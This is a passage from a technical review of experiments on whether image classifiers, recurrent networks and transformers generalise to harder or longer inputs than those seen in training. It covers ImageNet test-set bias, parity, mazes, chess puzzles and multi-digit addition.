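| Easy images | 800 | 200 |
| Hard images | 200 | 800 |
| Easy images with eight votes | 155 | 39 |
| Hard images with eight votes | 24 | 97 |
| Average true selection frequency of images with eight votes | 86% | 69% |

The matched images have the same measured frequencies, but most of those from the candidate pool are hard images that got a high count by chance. A new set built this way is harder than the original, even though each measurement is unbiased.

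More votes reduce the problem. In a simplified version of the selection process, Engstrom and colleagues derived a formula for the true frequencies in the new set:

new set = n/(n + k) × ImageNet distribution + k/(n + k) × candidate distribution

Here n is the number of workers per image, and k depends on the shape of the candidate distribution. For k = 4, ten workers give a set that is 71% as intended and 29% like the unfiltered pool. With forty workers, the 29% falls to 9%.

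The votes used to choose the images cannot reveal this error, because they still include the counts that were high by chance. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected forty new votes per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images now appeared harder. Both figures are higher than those of Recht and colleagues, probably because Engstrom's team admitted only workers with a good record and paid them more. The same bias appeared in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected. When Engstrom's team selected images using five votes each and measured them with the remaining votes, the average frequency dropped by 2 to 3 points.

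To find out how much this had lowered accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues estimated the models' accuracy on the new images at each level of selection frequency, then weighted the levels by their shares in the original set, as in the previous section's sum over difficulty bands. This reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even forty votes leave some noise, so they corrected further in two ways. The jackknife, which estimates the remaining bias from how the result changes when single votes are left out, gave a gap of 4.6 points. Fitting a statistical model to the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, with an uncertainty of 1.5. On this last estimate, the harder mix of images accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

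Engstrom and colleagues could not explain the remaining 3.6 points. Some of it may be more of the same bias, because their analysis does not account for some workers selecting images more readily than others. Workers' standards may also have changed over the years. The original images had satisfied both the workers who built ImageNet and a later group, while the new images only had to satisfy the later group. Models may also have been tuned to the old test set. After the correction, a gain of one point on the old images corresponds to a gain of 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, so better models no longer clearly lose less. This removes some of Recht and colleagues' evidence against tuning.

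The two teams disagree about whether the new set had the same mix of difficulty as the old one, but both their results show that accuracy depends heavily on the mix. A 4.5-point difference in average selection frequency went with a loss of about 8 points in accuracy, even though the images came from the same kind of source and covered the same categories, and people had checked the labels. Accuracy on the three test sets of Recht and colleagues differed by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks (the standard type for images at the time) developed since AlexNet. A network's accuracy on ImageNet therefore applies to the particular mix of difficulty that the annotators' votes produced.

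Selection frequency is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Many ImageNet categories have no exact definition, so workers may reject a clear photograph because they disagree about what the category covers. Recht and colleagues also did not establish which features of the less frequently selected images, such as small objects or unusual poses, make them harder for networks.

### How long people need to see an image

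*How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) measured an image's difficulty by how long a person has to see it to recognise the object in it. The images came from ImageNet and from ObjectNet, a test set of objects that Mechanical Turk workers photographed in their homes. An image appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds or for 10 seconds. A scrambled pattern immediately followed to interrupt further visual processing, and the participant then chose one of 50 object names, with no time limit.

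Seven people saw each image at each of the six durations, and nobody saw the same image twice. With 4,771 images, this gave 200,382 judgements. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which at least half of the participants named the object correctly.

To compare whole datasets, Mayo and colleagues counted the wrong answers among the 42 judgements for each image. Most images had few. They conclude that nearly 90% of measured performance on these benchmarks comes from images that are easy for people. That percentage depends on where one draws the line between easy and hard, but the distribution clearly shows that hard images are scarce.

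ObjectNet had almost the same distribution of difficulty as ImageNet, although its makers designed it to be less biased and models find it much harder. This complicates the explanation based on annotators' votes, since ObjectNet did not come from a web search followed by a majority vote on the results. Perhaps people tend to take recognisable photographs. Mayo and colleagues may also have made the two datasets look more alike by using only ObjectNet images in which the object was centred and clear after cropping. They discarded 229 of the original 5,000 images, including some that were unrecognisable.

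The models' accuracy fell steeply as minimum viewing time increased. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 and for a large version of CLIP, a model trained on images together with text:

| Minimum viewing time | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ObjectNet | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | 94.4% | 80.3% | 98.1% | 97.4% |
| 50 ms | 95.5% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 93.8% |
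| 100 ms | 85.2% | 62.9% | 92.6% | 88.7% |
| 150 ms | 84.7% | 53.3% | 91.0% | 81.3% |
| 250 ms | 79.6% | 44.8% | 86.0% | 78.2% |
| 10 s | 64.7% | 27.0% | 72.3% | 70.1% |

Changing the dataset also hurt performance more on harder images. ResNet-50's gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet grew from 14 points on the easiest images to 38 on the hardest, while CLIP's grew only from about 1 point to 2. An average over mostly easy images would hide much of this difference between the models.

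In a smaller laboratory experiment with 12 people and 200 images, participants recognised nearly everything when they had 10 seconds. The hard images were therefore mostly recognisable, so bad photographs and wrong labels can't explain all the models' errors on them. With only seven judgements per duration, some images must be in the wrong row of the table. These random errors mix easy and hard images, which would make the fall in accuracy look smaller than it is.

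The study covers a narrow part of vision. All 50 categories are household objects, and the team cropped each image around its object, which removed the need to find it in a cluttered scene. A preliminary run on 340 images from COCO, a dataset of more complex scenes, gave a similar distribution. The percentages should not be applied to models from 2026, because the tested models date from 2023 or earlier and CLIP's strong results suggest that a different kind of training can considerably improve accuracy on hard images.

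Mayo and colleagues compared the datasets with what people can recognise. They did not measure how often a home robot or a car would meet images that take a person ten seconds to recognise. Their results support Bansal and colleagues' claim that the benchmark contains few hard examples, but do not show whether hard examples are more common in real applications. Answering that would require separate measurements for each application.

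### Hard images and larger puzzles

ImageNet contains some hard images, though they are rare. The test set that Recht and colleagues replicated has 50 images in each of 1,000 categories. If 1% of these 50,000 images were hard, there would be 500, enough to measure a model's accuracy on them to within about four or five percentage points. At the same rate, the training set, which has more than a million images, would contain thousands. By contrast, Bansal and colleagues train on strings of a single length and mazes of a single size, so their training sets contain no longer strings or larger mazes.

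A hard image, such as a smeared photograph, does not necessarily require more computation steps than an easy one. ResNet-50 may fail to recognise a mug because its training set had too few images of mugs from below, and extra layers or iterations might not help.

Mayo and colleagues found that ResNet-50 tended to settle on its final answer in later layers for images that people needed longer to recognise. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a network that judges three-dimensional shapes. When the researchers grouped trials by the layer at which the network reached its solution, that layer had a rank correlation of 0.80 with people's average reaction time. Both networks have a fixed number of layers, so these results concern how much of the available computation an image uses and do not show that any image needs more.

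*Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) describes models that can vary the time they spend on each image. The researchers tested 100 of them on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and measured an image's difficulty by how much people disagreed about its label. Difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human reaction time but only 0.16 with the time the models used, so it is a weak predictor of how many steps a model will spend on an image. The models did tend to take longer on images that slowed people down, even among images of equal difficulty.

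Difficulty is much more firmly linked to the number of computation steps in running parity than in image classification, because longer strings require more steps. A network that does well on hard photographs may have learned better visual features without being able to carry out a longer computation.

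## Experiments with recurrent networks that run longer on harder puzzles

To test longer computations directly, researchers have trained recurrent networks on small sums, bit strings and mazes and then given them much larger ones.

In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained a recurrent network called the Neural GPU to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits. They tested it on numbers of up to 2,000 bits and found no errors. The Neural GPU stores the whole input in a grid of numbers and updates the grid once for every symbol in the input, so longer inputs get more steps. Each update is a convolution, which computes each new value from the neighbouring values and uses the same weights everywhere, so the same parameters work on a grid of any length.

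The result came from a search over 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds. Usually only a few of the trained networks still worked at 2,000 bits, although many more worked at 200. In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) trained larger versions on 13 tasks with about 15 seeds each. Nearly all of these runs fitted the training data, but only 53% exceeded 99% accuracy on much longer inputs. A better design can reduce this dependence on luck. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) report a version in which every trained network had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than the training inputs.

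### Why random long sums are easy

Adding two long numbers is only hard if a carry has to travel a long way. In the sum 0101 + 0010 = 0111 there are no carries, and each output bit depends only on the two input bits in the same position. In 0111 + 0001 = 1000, the carry from the last position changes all three bits to its left.

In a random binary sum, a carry starts wherever both bits are 1, which happens at a quarter of the positions. It passes through the next position only if the two bits there differ, which happens half the time, so the chance that it passes through k positions is 2^−k. About 500 carries start in a random 2,000-bit sum, and the longest typically passes through about nine positions. Only about one such sum in 2,000 has a carry that passes through 20. A network that lost every carry after 20 positions would get about 99.95% of random 2,000-bit sums completely right, but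 would fail to add 1 to a number made of 2,000 ones.

Price and colleagues found that some trained networks that were right on more than 99% of long random sums failed on a much larger share of sums with long carries. They also found failures in multiplication. One network multiplied random decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly and could multiply 2 by 2, but it could fail at 2 by 2 when both numbers were written with many leading zeros.

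Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, trained a Neural GPU that handles long carries well. The training sequences had up to 20 symbols, and at length 900 the model scored 97% on random sums and 98.5% on sums with long carries. Robinson put digits of the same place value side by side, while Kaiser and Sutskever presented one number after the other. The side-by-side format makes addition easier to learn, which may explain the difference in results.

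Robinson suspected that the remaining errors came from small inaccuracies that build up over hundreds of steps. Rounding the network's internal values to a few fixed levels after each step raised both scores to 100%. On a third task, checking whether parentheses balance, rounding left an error rate of 1%. In that task, the number of different values the network stored at a single position grew exponentially with input length. Since the rounded network has only finitely many such values, a method like this must fail at some length.

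Running parity is a safer test than addition, because each output depends on all the bits before it, even in a random string.

### Adding iterations after training

A Neural GPU runs for a number of steps that depends only on the length of the input. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead let the tester choose the number of steps, and asked whether a network trained with few steps would solve harder problems when given more.

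The experiments used running parity, mazes and chess puzzles. The parity networks trained on 32-bit strings and were tested on strings of 40, 44 and 48 bits. The maze networks trained on images of 50,000 mazes with 9×9 cells and were tested on images of 10,000 mazes with 13×13 cells. A maze counted as solved only if the network marked exactly the cells on the shortest path. The chess networks trained on easy puzzles, which had lower Lichess ratings, and were tested on hard puzzles with higher ratings.

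Each network began with a convolutional layer that turned the problem into internal values, and ended with three more that turned the final values into an answer. In between, the recurrent networks repeated a single block of four convolutional layers, so a recurrent network with 10 iterations had 1 + 4 × 10 + 3 = 44 layers. The team compared it with a feed-forward network of the same depth, in which every block had its own parameters.

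Both kinds of network scored above 99% on new 32-bit strings. With no extra iterations, the recurrent ones did somewhat better on 40-bit strings:

| Layers | Recurrent | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 44 | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| 48 | 35.2% | 22.8% |

Running the recurrent networks for longer produced the larger gains. With enough added iterations, they solved more than 90% of the harder test strings. On mazes, networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13×13 test set, and with five more iterations they solved more than 70%. The gains on chess were modest.

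Extra depth alone does not explain the improvement. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers. The best results were 53% on 40-bit strings and 27% on 44-bit strings, and neither came from the deepest network. Feed-forward networks can handle strings of these lengths, since those trained directly on them scored above 99%. They failed only when they were trained on shorter strings and tested on longer ones.

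The chess results are harder to interpret because the recurrent networks also did better on new easy puzzles, by 92% to 84%. Part of their lead on hard puzzles may therefore come from being better at chess puzzles in general. However, Schwarzschild and colleagues note that the gap was larger on the hard puzzles.

### Overthinking

Running a network for longer can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a maze for which the output was correct for two iterations before a few pixels changed again. Bansal and colleagues found that such networks could lose nearly all their correct answers if they ran for too long, and called this problem overthinking. A tester who does not know the answers therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Schwarzschild and colleagues had used the output in which the network was most confident, but this helped only a little with overthinking.

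Bansal and colleagues write a recurrent network that runs for m iterations as

f(x; m) = h(rᵐ(p(x)))

where p turns the problem x into internal values, rᵐ means applying the block r to them m times, and h turns the result into an answer. They set m to 30 in training. Ordinary training only compares the answer after the last iteration with the solution. It therefore puts no direct constraint on what iteration 31 does to a correct answer.

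The formula also shows that the network receives x only once, at the start. This is a second weakness, because if repeated processing damages the internal values, the network cannot recover the lost information about the problem.

Their first remedy, called recall, supplies the problem x again at every iteration. The update to the internal values φ changes from φ → r(φ) to φ → r([φ, x]), where the brackets mean that the block r receives φ and x together.

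The second remedy, the progressive loss, changes the training. For each batch of examples, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random number n between 0 and m − 1, and run the network for n iterations.
2. Treat the resulting values as a new starting point. From here on, the training step ignores how the network arrived at them.
3. Draw a random number k between 1 and m − n, run k more iterations and compare the answer with the solution.
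4. Combine this error with the usual error after m iterations, as (1 − α) × usual error + α × progressive error.

The network cannot detect which iteration it is on, so it has to learn a block that improves a partial solution whenever it is applied, rather than one that does different things at iterations 5 and 20. But training never goes beyond m iterations, so the improvement is not guaranteed to continue at iteration 500.

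The best weight α differed greatly between tasks. It was 1 for parity, 0.01 for mazes and 0.5 for chess.

### Results at 512 bits and 59×59 cells

Bansal and colleagues trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles. The table gives the average accuracy at the best number of iterations, with the next 100,000 puzzles as the chess test:

| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
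|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0% | 0% | 61.2% |
| Recurrent | 0% | 0% | 78.8% |
| Recurrent, progressive loss | 11.3% | 0% | 82.3% |
| Recurrent, recall | 96.2% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Recurrent, both | 97.1% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

Recall accounted for most of the improvement on parity and mazes. On parity, the progressive loss hardly changed the accuracy of networks with recall, but it halved the number of iterations they needed, from 466 to 237. On mazes, the progressive loss raised average accuracy by about 15 points and made the results much more consistent. Starting from a random iteration also helped, since accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97% to 90% when the team always set n to 0.

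None of the networks could have solved the long strings in the 30 iterations used in training. Each convolution moves information by at most one position, so the first bit can affect the last of 512 outputs only after more than 100 iterations.

On chess, either remedy alone gave most of the roughly four-point improvement. Combining them mattered more for stability, because only the networks with both kept their accuracy as the number of iterations rose. The gains seemed to level off on still harder puzzles.

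The team also tested a maze network on 100 mazes of 201×201 cells, and it solved 74. For 20 of the other 26, its output had one wrong pixel out of 166,464. The network solved an 801×801 maze as well.

Networks that solve most mazes of one size can fail on larger ones, so testing at a single larger size can miss the failure. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues replaced the progressive loss with one that penalised errors more heavily at later iterations. The resulting networks solved 93.8% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes.

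The reported accuracy depends partly on choices a user might not be able to make. The team chose the width of the parity network partly by its results on 512-bit strings, which a user without solved hard examples could not do. The averages also leave out networks whose training accuracy was below 99%, including about half of those trained on chess, but a user could apply this filter too because it requires no hard examples.

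In *NeuralSolver*, Esteves, Vasco and Melo (2024) repeated the experiments with ten random seeds. The networks with recall and the progressive loss were almost perfect on 512-bit strings. On 59×59 mazes they averaged 91%, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Nine perfect runs and one at about 10% would give roughly these figures, so a few runs probably failed completely. When Esteves and colleagues drew the mazes as smaller images, with 11×11 pixels in training and 61×61 in testing, the average fell to 43%.

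Their own design, which replaced the repeated block with a recurrent layer that regulates what it stores, reached 100% on 59×59 mazes and 99.97% on the redrawn ones. It had 53,000 parameters on mazes, compared with 784,000 for the earlier design, and did not use the progressive loss. Extrapolation therefore depends heavily on the architecture, but not on this loss.

### Disturbing a network while it runs

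Bansal and colleagues altered their networks' internal values to find out how the networks avoided overthinking. In one test, they ran a network on maze A, then replaced its internal values with those produced by 50 iterations on maze B, while still giving it maze A as input.

A network without recall can only solve B after the swap, because it no longer has any information about A. A network with recall receives both the values for B and the image of A. Networks with recall solved A in 97% of cases when trained without the progressive loss and in 100% when trained with it. They also recovered after the team added random noise to the values or set them all to zero.

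On running parity, the team flipped one input bit after the network had finished. The time the network took to correct its answer fell linearly as the flipped bit got closer to the end of the string. This is what one would expect if the network passes the parity along the string, because a later bit affects fewer outputs.

Bansal and colleagues concluded that the networks converge to a fixed point, a set of internal values φ* that the block no longer changes:

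φ* = r([φ*, x])

Once a network reaches a fixed point with the right answer, further iterations do not change the answer. On 13×13 mazes, the change from one iteration to the next shrank in networks with recall and grew rapidly in networks without it.

### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues studied a related property, path independence, in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). A network is path independent if its long-run behaviour on a problem doesn't depend on the internal values it starts from. The swap test checks this for one unusual starting point. According to Knutson and colleagues, path independence was strongly correlated with success on harder problems in the 2022 work.

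Anil, Pokle and colleagues encouraged the property by starting half of each training batch from random values and half from zeros, and by varying the number of steps. They used an implicit network, whose output is a fixed point found by a numerical solver.

Knutson and colleagues ran that network and the best maze network of Bansal and colleagues for 3,000 iterations, then tracked their internal values for another 400. The implicit network settled on a fixed point for every maze, while the values in the other network usually kept changing. On 98 of 100 mazes of 59×59 cells, the second network alternated between two sets of values, and on the other two it switched between two loops. It still solved all 100 because its final layers turned the different internal values into the same path.

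A stable correct answer therefore does not require a fixed point. Reaching one is not enough either, because the implicit network did so on every 69×69 maze and still got some of them wrong. Path independence can indicate that extra iterations are safe, but it does not guarantee a correct answer. A network that gave the same answer to every maze would be perfectly path independent and almost always wrong.

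The numerical solver can also limit an implicit network. In the published code, the solver could store only 40 earlier steps, and the implicit network failed on every 49×49 maze. When Knutson and colleagues raised that limit to 1,000, the same trained network did well.

### Lipschitz constraints

A stricter approach limits how far apart the block can move two sets of internal values. The block has Lipschitz constant L if, for all values a and b and the same problem x,

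‖r([a, x]) − r([b, x])‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

If L is below 1, every iteration brings the two sets closer together. All starting points then lead to the same fixed point, so the network is path independent and cannot end up in a cycle. Tran and colleagues cite *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) for the finding that networks with few internal values can overthink despite the progressive loss, and that Lipschitz constraints help prevent this.

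Such a constraint makes it harder to carry information over long distances. Two 512-bit strings that differ only in the first bit must have opposite last outputs. If the network starts from the same values on both, the values at the last position are still identical after 100 iterations, because the effect of the first bit has not reached it. By then, each run's distance from its fixed point is at most L^100 times what it was at the start. For L = 0.99 this is 37%, so the two fixed points can still differ enough at the last position to give opposite outputs. For L = 0.9 it is 0.003%, so they are almost the same there. For any L below 1, the effect of the first bit becomes too small to detect reliably once the strings are long enough.

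### DART

Tran and colleagues argue that overthinking is only part of the problem. As a puzzle grows, wrong solutions multiply much faster than right ones, and ordinary training gives the network little guidance about solutions that are nearly right. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Recurrent Training (DART), softens the target and adds a second network.

In ordinary training, the target for each cell assigns a probability of 1 to the correct value and 0 to the others. DART adds random noise to these numbers and rescales them into probabilities, while keeping the correct value the most likely. The second network, called a critic, receives a puzzle with a proposed solution and learns to score these noisy correct solutions higher than the main network's output. The main network learns to match the correct solution and to get high scores from the critic, which is needed only during training.

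Tran and colleagues tested DART on networks with recall. The maze networks again trained on 9×9 mazes, and the chess networks on the 500,000 easiest puzzles:

| Training | 31×31 mazes, best | Chess, best | Chess after 50 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 80.8% | 0.9% |
| Progressive loss | 75.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| DART | 99.9% | 84.8% | 11.1% |
| DART and progressive loss | 98.8% | 83.6% | 83.5% |
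| Label smoothing | 98.2% | 79.3% | 0.1% |

DART was best on mazes, but on chess it did not prevent overthinking. In a sample of 512 puzzles, the ordinary network produced the right move at some iteration in 85% of cases, but its final answer was always wrong. With DART, 16% of the final answers were right. The progressive loss prevented nearly all of this decline.

The maze comparison is less convincing than it looks. Label smoothing, a much simpler technique that spreads some of the target probability equally over all values, gave most of the improvement without a critic. Results varied greatly between runs, with one ordinary network solving nearly all the 31×31 mazes and another only 47.9%. The progressive loss also did far worse here than in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, where it reached 97% on much larger 59×59 mazes. Tran and colleagues used a repeated block with two layers instead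 of four, which may have weakened this baseline.

They also tried DART on a Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025). It keeps a current answer and a separate set of working values. A small block updates the working values several times before each revision of the answer, and the whole cycle then repeats. The model trained on 1,000 Sudoku grids with 20% of the cells blank, and the test puzzles had more blanks. Depth in the table measures how much computation the model used, and 42 was the depth in training:

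| Blank cells | Ordinary, depth 42 | Ordinary, depth 84 | DART, depth 42 | DART, depth 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| 40% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| 50% | 32.3% | 32.6% | 37.5% | 38.5% |

DART helped more as the puzzles became harder, but accuracy still fell steeply. Doubling the computation raised accuracy by at most one point, whereas extra iterations made the harder instances of parity and mazes solvable. The training puzzles had only 16 of 81 cells blank, and most of those can probably be filled by checking the row, column and box, so training rarely required the model to learn longer chains of deduction. Tran and colleagues suggest that such networks also lack ways to check a guess and undo it.

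The Sudoku experiment also relied partly on hard examples. Tran and colleagues saved several versions of the model during training and chose among them using separate puzzles with the same share of blanks as the test puzzles. A developer who has only easy puzzles could not do this.

### Whether the networks learned an algorithm

Some direct evidence suggests that these networks work step by step. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at a parity network's output after each iteration and saw that the network settled the early bits first and then moved along the string, which resembles the obvious method of computing running parity.

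Knutson and colleagues compared the maze-solving network of Bansal and colleagues with dead-end filling, an algorithm that repeatedly blocks off cells with only one way out. The network's output was identical to that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, including many that dead-end filling gets wrong. These shared mistakes are strong evidence that the network uses dead-end filling, since matching correct answers could come from two different methods.

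The mistakes occurred in mazes with loops. Every cell on a loop has at least two ways out, so dead-end filling leaves the whole loop in the output alongside the path. The network did the same. Its accuracy fell rapidly as Knutson and colleagues added loops, and running it for more than 30 iterations did not help because its method had already finished with the wrong result.

The network may have learned a correct algorithm for a different task from the one its developers intended, so whether it failed to learn depends on which task it is judged by. None of its training mazes had loops, and in a maze without loops, filling in the dead ends always finds the shortest path. "Find the shortest path" and "remove the dead ends" therefore had the same answers throughout the training data, just as true parity and truncated parity have the same answers on 32-bit strings.

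That defence does not apply to the other change Knutson and colleagues made. In all the training mazes, only one path led away from the start. When they allowed several, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved all of them. The implicit network's accuracy fell from 100% to 94%. Both networks failed more often as the number of paths from the start increased. Some wrong answers were off by a pixel or two, and others lacked large parts of the path.

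The network of Bansal and colleagues, given 3,000 iterations, solved all the test mazes up to 99×99 when only one path led from the start. When several paths were allowed, it failed on about the same share of mazes at every size, so the failures do not seem to come from errors that build up over a long route. The network may have learned something about the start that was always true in training, but Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern separating the mazes it solved from those it failed.

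Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some with loops, which had been missing from the earlier training. Even a very small proportion of loops in training greatly improved accuracy on test mazes with loops. But the new networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer matched any algorithm that the team could identify. A developer who makes a network more reliable on one kind of change would therefore have to retest whether it still extrapolates to larger problems.

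## Experiments with transformers on inputs longer than those in training

An ordinary transformer passes its input through each layer once, so users cannot run it for longer on a harder problem, as they can with a recurrent network. To find out what transformers can still learn from short inputs, researchers train small ones from scratch on a single task. They therefore know the length of the longest training input, which outsiders rarely know for a language model trained on much of the internet. They report accuracy separately for new inputs of the training lengths and for longer inputs.

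### Adding numbers digit by digit

Addition is a popular task for these experiments. To compute 478 + 325 = 803, a transformer that writes the answer in the usual order has to output the 8 first. The 8 is 4 + 3 plus a carry, and that carry depends on every digit further right, because 7 + 2 only reaches 10 with the carry from 8 + 5. With longer numbers, more digits can affect the first digit of the answer.

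Writing all three numbers backwards, as 874 + 523 = 308, removes this problem. The transformer first outputs the 3, which depends only on the 8 and the 5. Each later digit depends on one pair of digits and the carry from the previous step, so the same rule gives the second digit and the hundredth.

The transformer still has to find the right pair of digits. With n-digit numbers in this format, the two digits it needs are 2n + 2 and n + 1 symbols before the digit it is writing. That is 82 and 41 symbols for 40-digit numbers, and 202 and 101 for 100-digit numbers. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, consider this search the main difficulty because the addition step has only 200 possible inputs (two digits and a carry). When they trained models on numbers of up to 10 digits and tested them on 11-digit numbers, the models often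 summed the digits next to the correct ones instead.

Index hints, which Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced in their work on the RASP-L conjecture, make the search easier. They put the same letter before all digits of the same place value:

a8b7c4 + a5b2c3 = a3b0c8

After writing "b", the model can find the earlier b's and add the digits that follow them, so it no longer has to work out how far back those digits are. Similarly, in experiments by Han and colleagues, a model extrapolated on one task because it could find its target by content, although it would have failed using position alone.

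The hints also limit the length of the sums the model can do. Zhou, Alon and colleagues used an ordered set of 102 labels and started each training sum at a random place in the set, so that training covered every label even though no sum had more than 40 digits. A 100-digit sum needs up to 101 labels, but a 150-digit sum would need more than the set contains, so the designer has to choose a maximum length before training.

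### Position encodings

Transformers usually receive information about the order of symbols through a position encoding. The main kinds in these experiments are:

| Encoding | How it represents position |
|---|---|
| Absolute | A separate vector for each position |
| ALiBi | A penalty on attention that grows in proportion to distance |
| RoPE | A rotation of internal vectors that makes attention depend on distance |
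| FIRE | A learned function of distance, scaled by position |
| NoPE | No encoding; the model infers order because each position can only attend to earlier ones |

FIRE adds the following amount to the attention that position i pays to position j:

b(i, j) = f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max(L, i))), with ψ(x) = log(cx + 1)

Here f is a small neural network, and c and L are learned numbers. The distance i − j is never larger than i, so the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the input is. Longer inputs therefore don't require f to handle numbers larger than those in training, on which feed-forward networks tend to make errors.

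Kazemnejad and colleagues compared position encodings in 2023 and, as Zhou and colleagues report, found that transformers with no position encoding (NoPE) did best on simple algorithmic tasks. Zhou, Alon and colleagues got a different result on reversed addition with index hints. Their best model with the FIRE encoding was nearly perfect up to 100 digits, while models with the other encodings or NoPE became visibly less accurate beyond 60.

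The best position encoding evidently depends on the format of the data. Without index hints, models with FIRE or NoPE did poorly even on new 40-digit sums, although they had trained on sums of that length. Random gaps between the digits slightly helped models with RoPE but hurt those with FIRE or NoPE. Randomised positions, which number the symbols in increasing order but skip values at random, improved FIRE but made another distance-based encoding much worse.

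Longer inputs contain positions that were absent from training, which is one obvious cause of failure but not the only one. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) addressed this cause by shifting the positions at random during training, so that training covered every position used in testing. Accuracy on longer inputs improved but was still imperfect.

McLeish and colleagues also succeeded on addition, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), by changing the position embeddings for digits. Fan, Du and colleagues object in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) that such embeddings are "tailor-made" for some arithmetic problems and may have no use beyond them. Index hints are open to the same objection, since labeling the digits by place value already solves the part of the problem that Zhou, Alon and colleagues consider hardest.

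### Ten runs with the same score on the training lengths

Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of 1 to 40 digits. They tested the models on 1,000 sums of each length and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Their best model, which combined FIRE, randomised positions, reversed digits and index hints, solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. That is 2.5 times the longest training length, compared with at most 1.5 times in the earlier work they list.

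This model was the best of ten. All ten were trained on the same sums in the same order and differed only in their random initial parameters. They all reached a training error close to zero and made no mistakes on new sums of the training lengths. On 100-digit sums their accuracy varied widely, and two solved almost none.

This result is the most direct experimental evidence against relying on i.i.d. scores. All ten models would have scored 100% on an i.i.d. test, including the two that failed almost completely on longer sums. D'Amour and colleagues had found a similar problem with image classifiers, but they did not test on larger problems.

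The order of the training examples also matters. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained 15 models, combining three sets of starting values with five orders of the data, and the models again differed greatly on long sums. Some starting values gave good results with every order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, so it depended on when training stopped. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, made good runs slightly more likely but did not remove the variation.

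A developer can easily generate long sums with correct answers and keep the model that does best on them. The 98% figure depends on choosing a model this way. If ten models do equally well on shorter instances of a task and nobody can solve or check the longer ones, the developer can't tell which model to keep.

The test sums were also fairly easy because Zhou, Alon and colleagues drew the digits at random, as in the experiments with Neural GPUs. The longest carry in a random 100-digit sum usually passes through only one or two positions. They found about as many errors with carries as without and concluded that carries were not a major obstacle, but their tests rarely included long ones.

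### Larger models and longer training examples

Yang and colleagues cite the 2022 experiments of Anil and colleagues as part of the growing evidence that model size and the number of examples often do not determine whether a transformer extrapolates to longer inputs. Yang and colleagues also describe 2021 work by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit sums had some success with 60-digit numbers, but beyond a certain amount of data, adding more made little difference.

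Zhou, Alon and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the length of the training sums:

| Longest training sums | Number of training sums | Sums the model could extend to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits |

The models trained on the shortest sums did worst even though they had the largest training sets, so a lack of examples cannot explain their poor performance. This fits a theorem by Henry and colleagues that longer training strings can help far more than additional short ones, although the theorem does not cover these transformers.

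Model size had a mixed effect. A model with 268 million parameters tended to do better than one with 25 million when the training sums had at most 20 digits. With longer training sums, the larger model did worse if it used FIRE or NoPE. A model with 5 million parameters solved 80% of 100-digit sums, more than the one with 268 million. The smallest model, with 2 million, deteriorated on longer sums. All of these models are far smaller than current language models and were trained only on addition.

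### Transformers that repeat their layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, like the recurrent networks of Schwarzschild and Bansal. Fan, Du and colleagues use it for tasks that a RASP-L program can solve if it runs in a loop. Parity is one of them, even though no known RASP-L program computes it in a single pass. In each iteration, the program shifts the input one place to the right, which moves the next bit into the answer position, and combines this bit with the answer so far. For the string 1011, the bits arrive from the right-hand end:

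| Iteration | Arriving bit | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

An n-bit string takes n iterations. Copying n symbols also takes n, and adding two n-digit binary numbers takes n + 1.

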